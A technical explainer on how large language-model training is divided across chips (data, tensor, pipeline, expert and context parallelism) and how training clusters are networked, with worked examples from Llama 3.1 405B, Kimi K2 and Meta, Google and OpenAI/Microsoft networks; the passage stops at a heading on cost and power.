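ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 add no traffic. A reduce-scatter gives each chip the summed gradients for its share of the parameters, the chip updates that share, and an all-gather distributes the new weights. In ZeRO-3, the chips all-gather each layer's weights just before using them and delete them afterward, in both the forward and backward passes. The PyTorch programming library's version, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), works the same way.

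ZeRO-3 works well only if each chip processes enough tokens for every weight it receives. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) calculates the ratio of computation to communication for Meta's H100s. Each 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes to send and requires 2 FLOP per token in the forward pass, so a chip that processes 8,192 tokens does 8,192 FLOP for every byte it receives. Meta's chips could do about 19,800 FLOP in the time the network took to deliver one byte, so they would have spent more than half their time waiting.

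The optimizer also affects how developers can divide the data. With Adam they can cut a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the gradient of the whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for the layers that all tokens share, DeepSeek assigned whole matrices to chips and padded the shares to equal size, which typically took less than 10% extra memory. DeepSeek also halved the traffic for the experts' gradients by rounding them to 16 bits. To keep rounding errors from building up, it replaced the usual reduce-scatter with an all-to-all, after which each chip added up the pieces in FP32.

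### Tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism divides the matrices themselves. The usual method comes from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software, and handles two consecutive matrices as a pair.

Suppose the input is (1, 2), the first matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the second has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). On a single chip, the first multiplication gives 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 1×1 + 3×2 = 7. The second gives 1×4 + 2×7 = 18 and 3×4 + 1×7 = 19. To use two chips, the developer divides the first matrix by rows and the second by columns:

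| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Row of the first matrix | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Result | 4 | 7 |
| Column of the second matrix | (1, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Partial output | (4, 12) | (14, 7) |
| After an all-reduce | (18, 19) | (18, 19) |

Each chip stores half of each matrix and does half the arithmetic. The chips exchange nothing between the two multiplications, because each chip's column of the second matrix multiplies only the number that chip computed. The function applied between the multiplications works on each number separately, so it requires no exchange either.

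Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and both need this exchange. Developers usually replace each all-reduce with an all-gather before the part and a reduce-scatter after it. Each chip then stores only some of the tokens between parts, which saves memory. With this change, each layer needs four exchanges in the forward pass and at least four in the backward pass.

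All four are exposed, because the next multiplication needs the result. Tensor parallelism also cuts the matrices into narrower slices, which lowers their arithmetic intensity. In a test on about 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues gained roughly 10% in speed by dividing the matrices 4 ways instead of 8, though the 4-way split takes more memory per chip.

### Pipeline parallelism

Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers, called stages, on different chips. Each stage sends its activations to the next stage in the forward pass and receives gradients back in the backward pass. Each transfer is a simple send between two chips. For 8,192 tokens in a model 16,384 numbers wide, it moves 268 MB at 16 bits per number.

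If the whole batch went through at once, only one stage would work at a time. GPipe, a system Google introduced in 2018, therefore divides the batch into microbatches. When stage 1 finishes the first microbatch, it starts on the second while stage 2 works on the first.

Some idle time remains while the pipeline fills and empties. Suppose there are p stages and m microbatches, and each stage takes time t to process one microbatch forward and backward. A stage works for mt, but the step lasts (m + p − 1)t, because the last stage begins p − 1 turns after the first. Therefore

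idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With 16 stages and 64 microbatches, the chips are idle for 15/79 = 19% of the time. Using 16 microbatches raises this to 48%, and using 256 lowers it to about 5%.

GPipe completes every forward pass before it starts the backward passes, so each chip must store activations for all m microbatches. A later schedule, "one forward, one backward", starts each microbatch's backward pass as soon as possible. The chips are idle for the same share of the time, but each stores activations for at most about p microbatches at once.

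Interleaving shortens the idle time by giving each chip v separate groups of layers instead of one. For example, with eight layers on two chips and v = 2, chip 1 holds layers 1, 2, 5 and 6, and chip 2 holds layers 3, 4, 7 and 8. The pipeline fills sooner because each chip passes on its results after fewer layers, and the idle share falls to (p − 1)/(vm + p − 1). With p = 16 stages, m = 64 microbatches and v = 8, the idle share is 2.8%. Interleaving requires v times as many sends between chips.

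*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) expresses idle time as a fraction of computing time, (p − 1)/(vm), rather than of total time. The two fractions are close when idle time is short, but with 16 stages, 16 microbatches and no interleaving, idle time is 94% of computing time and 48% of total time.

### Expert parallelism

Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from Nvidia, describes four steps:

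1. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token and picks the best few.
2. An all-to-all sends each token to the chips that hold its experts.
3. Each chip runs its experts on the tokens it has received.
4. A second all-to-all returns the results, and the original chip combines them.

In each all-to-all, a chip sends about

T × K × h × (n − 1)/n

numbers, where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the width of the model and n the number of chips that share the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has a width of 7,168 and picks 8 experts per token. With 4,096 tokens per chip and 64 chips, each chip sends 462 MB at 16 bits, and twice that for both exchanges. This happens in every expert layer, and again in the backward pass.

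Tensor parallelism would send even more data in this case. It needs every token in the group on all 64 chips, while expert parallelism sends each token to at most 8. The ratio is K/n, so here expert parallelism moves an eighth as much data. Expert parallelism also keeps each expert's matrices whole. Experts are small, so slicing them would make the multiplications on each chip inefficient.

Expert parallelism doesn't divide attention, which has no experts. In older software, the chips that divided a set of experts among themselves also had to be data-parallel replicas for attention. If a developer with 256 chips divided attention 4 ways by tensor and 2 ways by context, with 8 replicas and 4 pipeline stages, they could divide the experts at most 8 ways. Nvidia's software removes this restriction by grouping the same chips one way for attention and another way for the experts. All 64 chips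 in a stage can then divide one set of experts among themselves, and only the pipeline stages have to be the same for both groupings.

### Context parallelism

A long text can produce more activations than one chip can hold. Context parallelism divides the text among several chips, all using the same weights. Most of the model processes each token separately, so the chips don't need to exchange data for those parts. They do for attention, which processes each token using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, from each earlier token.

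Before each attention calculation, each of Meta's chips collects the keys and values held by the others. The chips have to wait for this exchange, but it grows in proportion to the length of the text while the computation grows with the square of the length, so waiting takes a smaller share of the time for longer texts. Chu and colleagues found that attention divided among two or four chips kept over 95% of its single-chip efficiency for texts longer than about 64,000 tokens. Another method, ring attention, passes the keys and values from chip to chip during the computation. Some of the exchange then overlaps with the computation, but the work is split into smaller pieces, and the method is harder to adapt when attention must be limited to tokens in the same document.

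Dividing the text into equal consecutive parts would also give the chips unequal work, because later tokens attend to more text. If a text is split into four equal chunks, the attention work for each is in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. With two chips, Meta gives one the first and last chunks and the other the middle two, so each has 8 units of work. The same pairing works for any number of chips.

### The order of choice

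The number of chips equals the product of the tensor, context, pipeline and data divisions. Expert parallelism usually reuses chips that hold data-parallel copies of the attention layers, so it doesn't multiply the total again. To choose the numbers, developers can proceed in this order:

1. Make the model fit in memory with as little division as possible.
2. Put the chips that exchange data most often on the fastest links.
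3. Use the remaining chips for data parallelism, up to the limit set by the batch size.

The memory estimate has to include activations. According to Nvidia's report, training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GPUs, with 4 pipeline stages and experts divided 64 ways, would need 36 GB per GPU for weights and gradients, 32 GB for optimizer data and 131 GB for activations. Adding pipeline stages or dividing the experts more ways reduces the first two amounts but not the activations. Recomputing only the activations that occupy a lot of memory but take little arithmetic to produce saves 42 GB per GPU and adds less than 5% to the computation.

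The fastest links connect chips within a scale-up domain, usually a server or rack, and a slower scale-out network connects these domains. Tensor parallelism belongs inside a domain because its chips exchange data frequently and computation has to wait for those exchanges. Data parallelism can use the slower network because its exchange happens once per step and mostly overlaps with computation.

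The chips that exchange the most data are not always the ones that most need to be close together. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*, estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model sends 2 GB in data-parallel exchanges and only 30 MB between pipeline stages. Yet when they tested placements on 96 GPUs at ByteDance, keeping the pipeline stages close together helped more than keeping the replicas close. Pipeline stages communicate through sends between two chips, and bandwidth for these had fallen by up to 70% across distant parts of the network, compared with 17% for the collective operations that replicas use. The best placement varied with the model and the type of GPU.

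*K2-V2* (2025) suggests dropping pipeline parallelism when the chips have enough memory and the batch is small, since a small batch provides few microbatches to keep the pipeline stages busy.

Developers can compare candidate layouts before a run. Meta built one tool to estimate memory use and another to predict speed. *RAPID-LLM* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator whose predictions were off by 10% on average in 124 tests of training and running models. That is accurate enough to reject poor layouts, but developers still need to try the best few briefly on real chips.

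### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's 2024 model is the best-documented large example. For most of its training on 16,384 H100s, each batch held about 16 million tokens in 2,048 texts of 8,192 tokens.

This left only one text for every eight chips, so Meta needed at least eight chips to share each text. It chose tensor parallelism of 8 because its servers held eight GPUs. A higher degree of tensor parallelism would have sent the most frequent exchanges over the slower network between servers.

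With tensor parallelism alone, each chip would have held an eighth of the model's weights and gradients, or about 300 GB with the gradients in FP32, which was too much to fit in its memory. ZeRO-3 could have divided them further, but with 8,192 tokens per exchange the chips would have waited on the network. Meta instead used 16 pipeline stages, which reduced the weights and gradients to about 19 GB per chip. It also divided the optimizer data among the replicas.

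One replica then used 8 × 16 = 128 chips, so the run had 128 replicas with 16 texts each. Sixteen microbatches for 16 stages would normally leave the chips idle 48% of the time. Meta interleaved the stages, with about one layer in each group, so v was 8. The formula then gives idle time of 15/(8 × 16) = 12% of computing time, and Chu and colleagues measured 12%. With 32 texts per replica, they measured 5%.

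For the final phase, Meta lengthened the texts to 131,072 tokens and kept about 16 million tokens in each batch, so a batch held only 128 texts. With 128 replicas, each would have received one text, and the chips would have been idle about 65% of the time even with interleaving. Meta instead divided each text among 16 chips and reduced the number of replicas to 8. Each replica again had 16 texts, and each chip still processed 8,192 tokens of each text. The layout became tensor 8 × context 16 × pipeline 16 × data 8 = 16,384 chips.

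The next table estimates the traffic in this final layout from the model's dimensions. It assumes 4-byte gradients and 2 bytes for all other numbers. The 128 chips that hold the same weights, 16 in each of the 8 replicas, add their gradients together.

| Division | When chips exchange data | Sent per chip per step | Can computation hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 8 | Four times per layer in each pass | About 240 GB | No |
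| Context, 16 | Once per layer in each pass | About 16 GB | No |
| Pipeline, 16 | After each group of layers | About 9 GB | Partly |
| Data, 8 | Once per step | About 19 GB | Mostly |

The rows also follow the order in which Meta assigned chips to links, from the fastest links to the slowest. Context comes before pipeline because 16 chips have to wait for one another in a context exchange, while a pipeline send involves only two.

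Doubling the number of GPUs from 8,192 to 16,384 with the same batch lowered utilization only from 43% to 41%, largely because interleaving reduced idle time in the pipeline. Meta attributes this drop to halving the number of texts per replica. Utilization was 38% in the long-text phase.

### A mixture-of-experts model: Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). *Dion3* (2026), a paper on optimizers, describes Kimi K2's training layout. The memory figures below use 16 bytes per parameter for Llama and 12 for Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained with a version of the Muon optimizer.

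| | Llama 3.1 405B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 1 trillion |
| Active per token | 405 billion | 32 billion |
| Training arithmetic per token | 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP | 1.9 × 10¹¹ FLOP |
| Weights, gradients and optimizer data | 6.5 TB | 12 TB |
| Main feed-forward matrix | 16,384 × 53,248 | 7,168 × 2,048 per expert |
| Tensor division | 8 | None |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | 16 |
| Expert division | – | 16 |
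| Chips per complete copy | 128 | 256 |
| Tokens per batch | 16 million | 67 million |

Kimi K2 needs almost twice as much memory as Llama but does about a thirteenth of the arithmetic per token. Its developers had to spread the parameters over many chips while keeping traffic between the chips low relative to this small amount of arithmetic.

Tensor parallelism suits Llama because its matrices are large. When Llama's feed-forward matrix is divided among eight chips, each slice is still 16,384 × 6,656, over seven times the size of a whole expert matrix in Kimi K2. Dividing a Kimi K2 expert eight ways would leave slices only 256 numbers wide. In Kimi K2's layout, each chip instead holds 24 complete experts from each expert layer in its stage.

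The 16 chips in a stage also process different texts, so each replica of the experts processes 16 streams of data. This spreads a batch over many chips without splitting the attention matrices. Assuming 4-byte gradients, the weights and gradients take about 23 GB per chip, which leaves room for activations on an 80-GB chip.

SK Telecom trained A.X K2 with a similar layout on newer hardware. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it used 512 B200s, with 8 pipeline stages, experts divided 8 ways and no tensor parallelism. Each stage has 64 chips, which hold 64 copies of the attention weights but only 8 copies of each expert. The 8 chips that share a set of experts are in the same server, so the all-to-all exchanges stay on its fast links. The company's previous model, trained on H200s, needed 16 stages. The B200's larger memory allowed the company to use 8 for A.X K2, which reduced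 idle time.

More memory can also remove the need for tensor parallelism. In a test with Qwen3-235B, another mixture of experts, Nvidia moved some activations to the servers' ordinary memory. This freed enough space to stop dividing the matrices between two chips and to divide the experts 64 ways instead of 16. Training speed rose by 15%.

### Signs of a bad layout

A poor layout can leave most of a cluster's speed unused. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) reports that switching to 16 pipeline stages and dividing the experts among 8 GPUs raised training speed by 174%, to 261 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. The site's network had constrained the original layout, so other clusters may gain less.

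The first check in a pipeline is to compare measured idle time with the idle time the formula predicts. If the two agree, more microbatches, more interleaving or fewer stages will reduce it. If measured idle time is much longer, one stage is probably slower than the rest. A stage that takes 20% longer than the others leaves them idle for about a sixth of the time.

Llama had this problem because the first stage also stored the table that turns tokens into numbers, and the last stage also computed the final predictions. Meta removed one layer from each of these two stages, leaving 126 layers instead of 128. In tests on a smaller version of the model, this raised speed by 6.5% and saved 5 GB of memory on the fullest chip. The freed memory also let Meta stop recomputing activations, which brought the total speed gain to 17.5%.

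Overloaded experts show up as uneven token counts and sudden peaks in memory use. If the busiest chip receives 1.5 times the average number of tokens, a chip with an average load is idle for a third of the time spent running experts. *HAPMoE* (2026) notes that the router's choices drift as training proceeds, so an imbalance can also develop during a run. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, or cap the number of tokens per expert. Tokens above the cap skip the expert, so a tight cap can harm the model. Nvidia's software can instead copy popular experts to other chips.

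Exposed exchanges appear in a timing trace as periods in which the chips communicate but do no arithmetic. Communication took 30 to 50% of the time in production training at ByteDance, according to He and colleagues. For models like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several servers, Nvidia says the all-to-all exchanges can take up to 60% of training time if developers do not optimize them. One remedy is to compute one microbatch while the tokens of another are in transit. If the computation takes less time than the exchange, the developer has to keep the experts on fewer, closer chips or process more tokens at a time.

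An exchange can take a long time because one chip is late to join, even if the network is fast. In Llama's long-text phase, chips spent 7.6% of the time waiting for context exchanges, and about two thirds of that was spent waiting for the slowest chip to join. Some chips had received texts made up of a few long documents, which take more attention work than many short ones. The slowest chip spent 1.44 times as long computing as the fastest. Hiding the data transfer completely would have sped up training by at most 2.6%.

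In a timing trace, the slowest chip in a group has the shortest exchanges, because the others are already waiting when it joins. But that chip may be late because it was waiting for a chip in another group. Chu and colleagues therefore find the slowest data-parallel group first, then search within it by pipeline stage, context group and tensor group until they reach a single chip.

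## How to connect the chips

The fastest links between chips are expensive and mostly reach only a few meters, so large clusters use them only within scale-up domains and connect the domains with a slower scale-out network. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay at a few hundred nanoseconds within a scale-up domain and in the microseconds between domains. On Nvidia's systems, bandwidth is about nine times higher within a domain than between domains.

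### Link speeds

Nvidia's scale-up links are called NVLink. Nvidia adds both directions together when it states their speed, so a Rubin GPU with "3,600 GB/s" can send 1,800 gigabytes per second while receiving as much. Makers rate network cards in gigabits per second in one direction, so the 1,600 gigabits per second of scale-out bandwidth in Nvidia's description of the Rubin platform is 200 gigabytes per second. The table converts everything to gigabytes per second in one direction. For Hopper, it uses the scale-out speed of Meta's H100s.

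| Generation | Largest scale-up domain | Scale-up speed per GPU | Scale-out speed per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8 GPUs | 450 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| Blackwell | 72 GPUs | 900 GB/s | 100 GB/s |
| Rubin | 72 GPUs | 1,800 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

Both connection speeds have doubled with each generation, but arithmetic speed has sometimes grown more. Rubin's FP8 speed is 3.9 times the B200's, so an FP8 training run on Rubin must do about twice as much arithmetic per byte sent to keep the chips equally busy.

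Scale-out networks for training rely on remote direct memory access (RDMA). A network card reads data from one chip's memory, and the card at the other end writes it directly into another chip's memory, so the servers' processors don't have to copy it. InfiniBand, a type of network from supercomputing, has RDMA built in, while Ethernet needs an additional protocol, usually RoCE. ByteDance used InfiniBand for the placement tests in the previous section. Meta uses RoCE, and OpenAI and Microsoft use an extension of it in their largest training clusters. Nvidia's current network cards support both InfiniBand and Ethernet.

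### Switched racks

In Nvidia's NVL72 design, all 72 GPUs in a rack connect to the same set of switches, and any GPU can reach any other at full NVLink speed. The main benefit over an eight-GPU server is that a much larger group can exchange data over these fast links. In the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, 64 chips share the experts and each sends 462 MB per all-to-all. On Blackwell, each all-to-all takes about 0.5 milliseconds if the 64 chips are in one rack and about 4.6 milliseconds if all the data crosses the scale-out network. The difference accumulates because the exchange happens four times per expert layer for each batch of tokens.

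NVLink switches can also do part of the arithmetic in a collective operation. If the switch adds the lists in an all-reduce and returns the sum, each chip sends its list once instead of about twice. Nvidia claims this reduces all-reduce traffic by up to 50% and speeds up tensor-parallel execution by up to 20%.

### Google's torus

Google connects its training chips directly to one another in a three-dimensional torus. This is a grid in which each chip has two neighbors along each dimension, and the last chip in every row links back to the first. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a torus of 9,600 chips for TPU 8t, Google's latest training chip. That is 133 times as many as in an NVL72 rack.

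A torus can be this large because each chip needs only six links, however many chips there are. But messages between distant chips have to pass through the chips in between. The longest route covers half of each dimension, so it takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips and would take 32 in a torus of 9,600 chips arranged 20 × 20 × 24. Long routes matter little for exchanges between neighbors, such as those in a ring, but they slow all-to-all exchanges. Google therefore gave TPU 8i, a related chip meant mainly for running models, a different layout whose longest route is seven hops.

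Optical circuit switches let Google rewire a torus without moving cables. They steer light from one fiber to another without reading the data. In the TPU v4 system, 48 of these switches connect 4,096 chips and assemble a separate torus for each job, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (Yoshizawa, 2026). A common type, which uses tiny moving mirrors, changes the path in milliseconds, but the whole procedure can take seconds because the transceivers and network cards have to restart. Operators can therefore rewire the network between jobs, but not between the exchanges of a training step.

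Google joins these tori with a separate scale-out network, Virgo. It can link over 134,000 TPU 8t chips and carry 47 petabits per second between two halves of the system. That works out to about 350 gigabits per second per chip if the 47 petabits counts both directions, or 700 if it counts only one.

### Clos networks

Most scale-out networks are Clos networks, also known as fat trees. Each chip connects to a switch in the bottom layer, and each bottom switch connects to many switches in the layer above, so any two chips can communicate over many routes. In the basic design, every switch below the top layer has as much bandwidth going up as going down, so the upper layers can carry all the traffic the chips can send.

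The number of ports on a switch limits the size of the network. A bottom switch with 64 ports connects to 32 chips below it and 32 switches above it. Each switch in the second layer can connect to 64 bottom switches, so two layers connect 64 × 32 = 2,048 chips. In general, switches with k ports connect k²/2 chips in two layers and k³/4 in three. With 64 ports, three layers connect 65,536 chips, which is too few for a training run on 100,000 chips.

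OpenAI and Microsoft get around this limit by using slower ports. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes their design. A switch with a total speed of 51.2 terabits per second can have 64 ports of 800 gigabits per second or 512 ports of 100. Each 800-gigabit network card splits its bandwidth into eight 100-gigabit links, and each link connects to a separate Clos network, or plane. With 512 ports per switch, two layers of switches can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 chips.

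| | Three layers, one plane | Two layers, eight planes |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches per 1,000 chips | 78 | 47 |
| Most switches on any route | 5 | 3 |
| Bandwidth a card loses if one link to its first switch fails | 100% | 12.5% |

For the same number of chips, the two-layer design needs two thirds of the optical parts and three fifths of the switches. But the software has to spread each chip's traffic evenly over eight planes, which ordinary RoCE does poorly because it sends each transfer along a single path.

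In a rail-optimized layout, the first GPU of every server connects to one group of switches, the second GPU to another, and so on. Each group forms a "rail". This suits models laid out like Llama 3.1 405B, whose tensor parallelism fills each eight-GPU server. Most exchanges between servers then involve GPUs in the same position, so the data stays on one rail and crosses fewer switches. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that more than 99% of GPU pairs never exchange data directly in a language-model run. A designer can therefore save money by leaving out the links between rails. A message to a GPU on another rail would then first travel over NVLink, within the sender's server, to a GPU on the destination rail. The added traffic is heaviest for all-to-all exchanges between experts in different servers.

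### Oversubscription

Operators often save money by oversubscribing a network, which means giving its upper layers less bandwidth than the chips below can use. At a ratio of 1:7, the links leaving a group of chips can carry a seventh of what the chips could send together. A chip with a 50 GB/s link still gets its full speed if few others are sending out of the group. If all of them send at once, each gets 50/7 ≈ 7.1 GB/s.

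Oversubscription slows training only slightly if most traffic stays within groups of chips, which depends on where the operator places the parts of the model. In a ring of 128 chips spread over four groups, only four of the 128 transfers leave a group if the ring visits the groups in order. If the order is random, about three quarters do.

### How long an all-reduce takes

In a ring all-reduce, n chips form a circle and each cuts its list of numbers into n pieces. In every step, each chip sends one piece to the next chip, which adds it to its own copy. After n − 1 steps, each chip holds the complete sum for one piece. The chips then pass these finished pieces around the ring, which takes another n − 1 steps. Each piece is 1/n of the list, so the total time is

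T = 2 × (n − 1)/n × S/W + 2 × (n − 1) × a,

where S is the size of the list in bytes, W is the bandwidth per chip in one direction, and a is the delay of each step. The first term barely changes as chips join the ring, but the second grows in proportion to n.

Each chip that trained Llama 3.1 405B held 1/128 of the weights, or 3.2 billion parameters. In 16 bits, their gradients take up 6.3 GB. The 128 chips that held the same weights had to add their gradients together at 50 GB/s per chip, so the first term is 1.98 × 6.3/50 = 0.25 seconds. A reasonable value for the delay is the 6.5 microseconds that Araujo and colleagues measured for a tiny message crossing both layers of their network. With that delay, the 254 steps add only 0.002 seconds.

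The all-reduce takes about 4% as long as the whole training step, and the chips can do much of it during the backward pass. A batch of 16.8 million tokens takes 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 16.8 × 10⁶ = 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16,384 H100s at 41% utilization complete in about 6.1 seconds. With 4-byte gradients and 2-byte weights, as in the earlier traffic estimate for this model, the exchange takes 0.38 seconds, or 6% as long as the step.

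At a tenth of the bandwidth, the 16-bit exchange would take 2.5 seconds, or 41% of the step. The backward pass takes about 4 seconds, so the exchange could in principle still run entirely during it. But this would be difficult, because the gradients are not all ready at the start and other exchanges use the same links.

Delay matters more for small lists and very large rings. A 1-megabyte list takes 0.04 milliseconds to send around a ring of 128 chips at 50 GB/s, but the delays at each step add another 1.7 milliseconds. In a single ring of 100,000 chips, the delay would total 1.3 seconds. Nvidia's communication library can arrange the chips as a tree instead, so that the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of chips.

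Real networks come close to the bandwidth in these calculations if they avoid congestion. In a test on 42,000 GPUs with 100 GB/s links, where each server exchanged large messages with a neighbor, Araujo and colleagues measured up to 92 GB/s.

### Meta's network for 100,000 GPUs

*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that Meta built for Llama 4. It spans several buildings, each with three layers of switches. The first layer connects the GPUs in a rack, the second connects the racks in an "AI zone", and the third connects the zones. The third-layer switches in each building also link directly to those in the other buildings.

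Traffic between zones and traffic between buildings are each oversubscribed 1:2.8. The ratio between zones was 1:7 in the network for Llama 3. If every chip sent data out of its zone at once over 50 GB/s links, each would get 18 GB/s, and the all-reduce in the example above would take 0.7 seconds. At 1:7 it would take 1.8 seconds.

The delay between two GPUs depends on how far apart they are, because a longer route has more switches and longer cables.

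| Location of the two GPUs | Delay (same rack = 1) |
|---|---|
| Same rack | 1 |
| Different racks, same zone | 7 |
| Different zones, same building | 15 |
| Different buildings | 30 |

A long delay can also reduce bandwidth, because a link reaches full speed only if enough data is in transit. At 50 GB/s and a round trip of 30 microseconds, this takes 1.5 MB. Sending much less leaves the link partly idle, while sending much more fills the switches' buffers and causes congestion. Meta wrote its own communication software partly to keep the right amount of data in transit. This and other changes, such as copying data fewer times within each GPU, shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12% compared with Nvidia's library.

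Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta adapts the model's layout to the network by keeping each replica within one zone or building, so that only the all-reduce between replicas crosses the slowest links. Training steps at this scale take about 20 seconds, which leaves plenty of time for that exchange.

### How much topology and placement matter

*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson et al., 2026) compares the torus and the Clos network mathematically. The comparison assumes that each chip has six links in the torus and one in the Clos network, all with the same speed. The torus is faster for all-gathers because of its extra links, but this advantage disappears if the chips have the same total bandwidth in both networks. For all-to-all exchanges, the formulas give about the same time for both networks at 512 chips, but the torus takes twice as long at 4,096 chips.

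They also found the Clos network faster for all-reduces at most sizes. This result is weak evidence about large gradients, because they assumed that each chip in the Clos network sends the whole list log₂ n times, or seven times for 128 chips. In a ring, each chip sends less than twice the length of the list in total.

A three-dimensional torus and a three-layer Clos network need the same number of links. The Clos network has fewer but larger switches, so it costs less unless the price of a switch rises faster than its number of ports. Chip placement also matters less in a Clos network. Scattering a group of chips at random over a three-dimensional torus triples the distance between them compared with placing them along one dimension. In a Clos network without oversubscription, poor placement adds at most four link delays and does not reduce bandwidth.

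Measurements on real clusters show effects from almost nothing to about 10%.

| Study | Chips | Comparison | Gain in training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 96 | Pipeline stages close together or not | 1.8 to 2.3% |
| He and colleagues | 208 | Planned placement or ByteDance's earlier system | 5.7% |
| He and colleagues | More than 9,600 | Planned placement or ByteDance's earlier system | 10.6% |

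He et al. looked for placements that keep each group of communicating GPUs within as few "minipods" as possible. A minipod is a set of racks that share second-layer switches. Rearranging servers inside one minipod changed speed by at most 0.3%, so a scheduler mainly needs to control which groups span more than one minipod. The 9,600-GPU result, from a production run that lasted more than a month, is the strongest evidence that placement matters at scale, although it covers only one company's network and one model.

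*Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that placement had little or no effect on how training scaled on three European supercomputers, JUPITER, Leonardo and Alps. According to the paper, this was because the exchanges already used all the bandwidth of the links, which hid the extra delay of longer routes. JUPITER was about twice as fast as Leonardo, which has the same topology, because JUPITER had better GPUs and more bandwidth. These jobs ran without competing traffic. At ByteDance, by contrast, bandwidth fell when groups spread over several minipods.

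Karfakis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in simulations of 24 to 36 chips. Replacing a plain grid with a torus, or with direct links between all chips at the same total bandwidth, made models run faster but did not speed up training. Training sends large messages, and their delivery time depends more on bandwidth than on the number of hops.

The right amount of bandwidth depends on the model. Bonato and colleagues recorded the exchanges in real jobs on up to 4,096 GPUs and calculated how long the same jobs would take on other networks. Large changes in bandwidth and delay hardly affected xAI's Grok-1, while bandwidth mostly limited Llama 70B. Their method keeps the original schedule of exchanges, so it cannot show what a developer would gain by adapting the schedule to a different network.

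### Congestion

Ordinary Ethernet switches choose a route for each transfer by applying a formula to its addresses. Two large transfers can end up on the same link and each get half the speed, even if other links are idle. Training is prone to these collisions because it involves a few very large transfers.

OpenAI and Microsoft's protocol, MRC, avoids congestion by spreading the packets of each connection over many routes, typically 128 to 256. When a packet runs into a queue at a switch, the switch marks it, and the sender avoids that route for a while. Packets arrive out of order, but each one contains the memory address where its data belongs.

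Spreading the packets does not help if many chips send to the same receiver at once, because the link to the receiver is the bottleneck. Ordinary RoCE networks pause the senders when this happens, which can also delay unrelated traffic. In MRC, a switch that has no room for a packet can instead remove its data and forward only the header, so that the receiver can immediately request the packet again.

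### Unstable links

A link "flaps" when it goes down and comes back, often within seconds. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry projection in which each optical part flaps once every 300,000 hours and fails permanently once every 10 million. A cluster with 100,000 optical parts would have a flap every three hours and a permanent failure about every four days.

Actual flap rates may be much higher. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulates a cluster of 64,000 nodes with 10 flaps per minute, a rate derived from worst-case estimates for real clusters. That is several hundred times the rate implied by the projection in Borrill's paper, which is about one flap every hour or two for a network of that size.

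How much a broken link slows communication depends mostly on how quickly the network stops using it. The Spectrum-X paper simulated a 256,000-node network in which a link between a node and its first switch failed. The slowest exchanges took 53% longer if the network took 100 milliseconds to adjust, and 260% longer if it took 300.

MRC reacts within tens of microseconds when a route between switches fails, because the sender stops using any route that loses a packet and tests it again later. Araujo and colleagues now largely ignore flaps (brief link interruptions) between switches. Flaps between servers and their first switches matter more. During a training run on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical module repeatedly interrupted links to three servers. Training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered without a restart. A flap in the network card's optical module still stops the job,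 because all of the card's links go through that module.

These reports come from the companies that developed and use MRC. Those companies had no large cluster on which to compare it directly with ordinary RoCE. The reports are good evidence that the protocol works at this scale, but they don't show how much time it saves.

### Slow links

A link can also keep working at a fraction of its speed. Each network card connects to its server through PCIe, a standard connection inside computers. According to Borrill, a fifth-generation PCIe link that has trouble starting up can fall back, without reporting an error, to first-generation speed, which is 12.8 times slower.

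Every piece of data in a ring passes through every chip, so one slow card slows the whole ring. A 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link carries about 64 GB/s, so after the fallback it carries at most 5 GB/s. In the Llama example, one such card would lengthen the all-reduce from 0.25 seconds to at least 2.5 seconds, delaying the entire run.

Congestion, flaps and slow links leave different traces:

| Problem | What the operator sees | How to confirm it |
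|---|---|---|
| Congestion | All links are up, but some exchanges are slow, and which ones changes with the traffic | Congestion marks and uneven load on parallel links |
| Unstable link | Short drops in training speed, or a failed job | Counts of link interruptions and lost packets |
| Slow link | The same group is slow in every step, with no errors | The link speed that the card reports, or a bandwidth test between pairs of chips |

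A slow exchange points to the network only if all the chips joined it on time.

Regular tests can find bad links before they affect a run. Software on Araujo and colleagues' servers probes every link each millisecond by sending packets to a switch and back. If packets to the first layer of switches return but packets to the second layer do not, the fault is between the two layers.

### Cost and power

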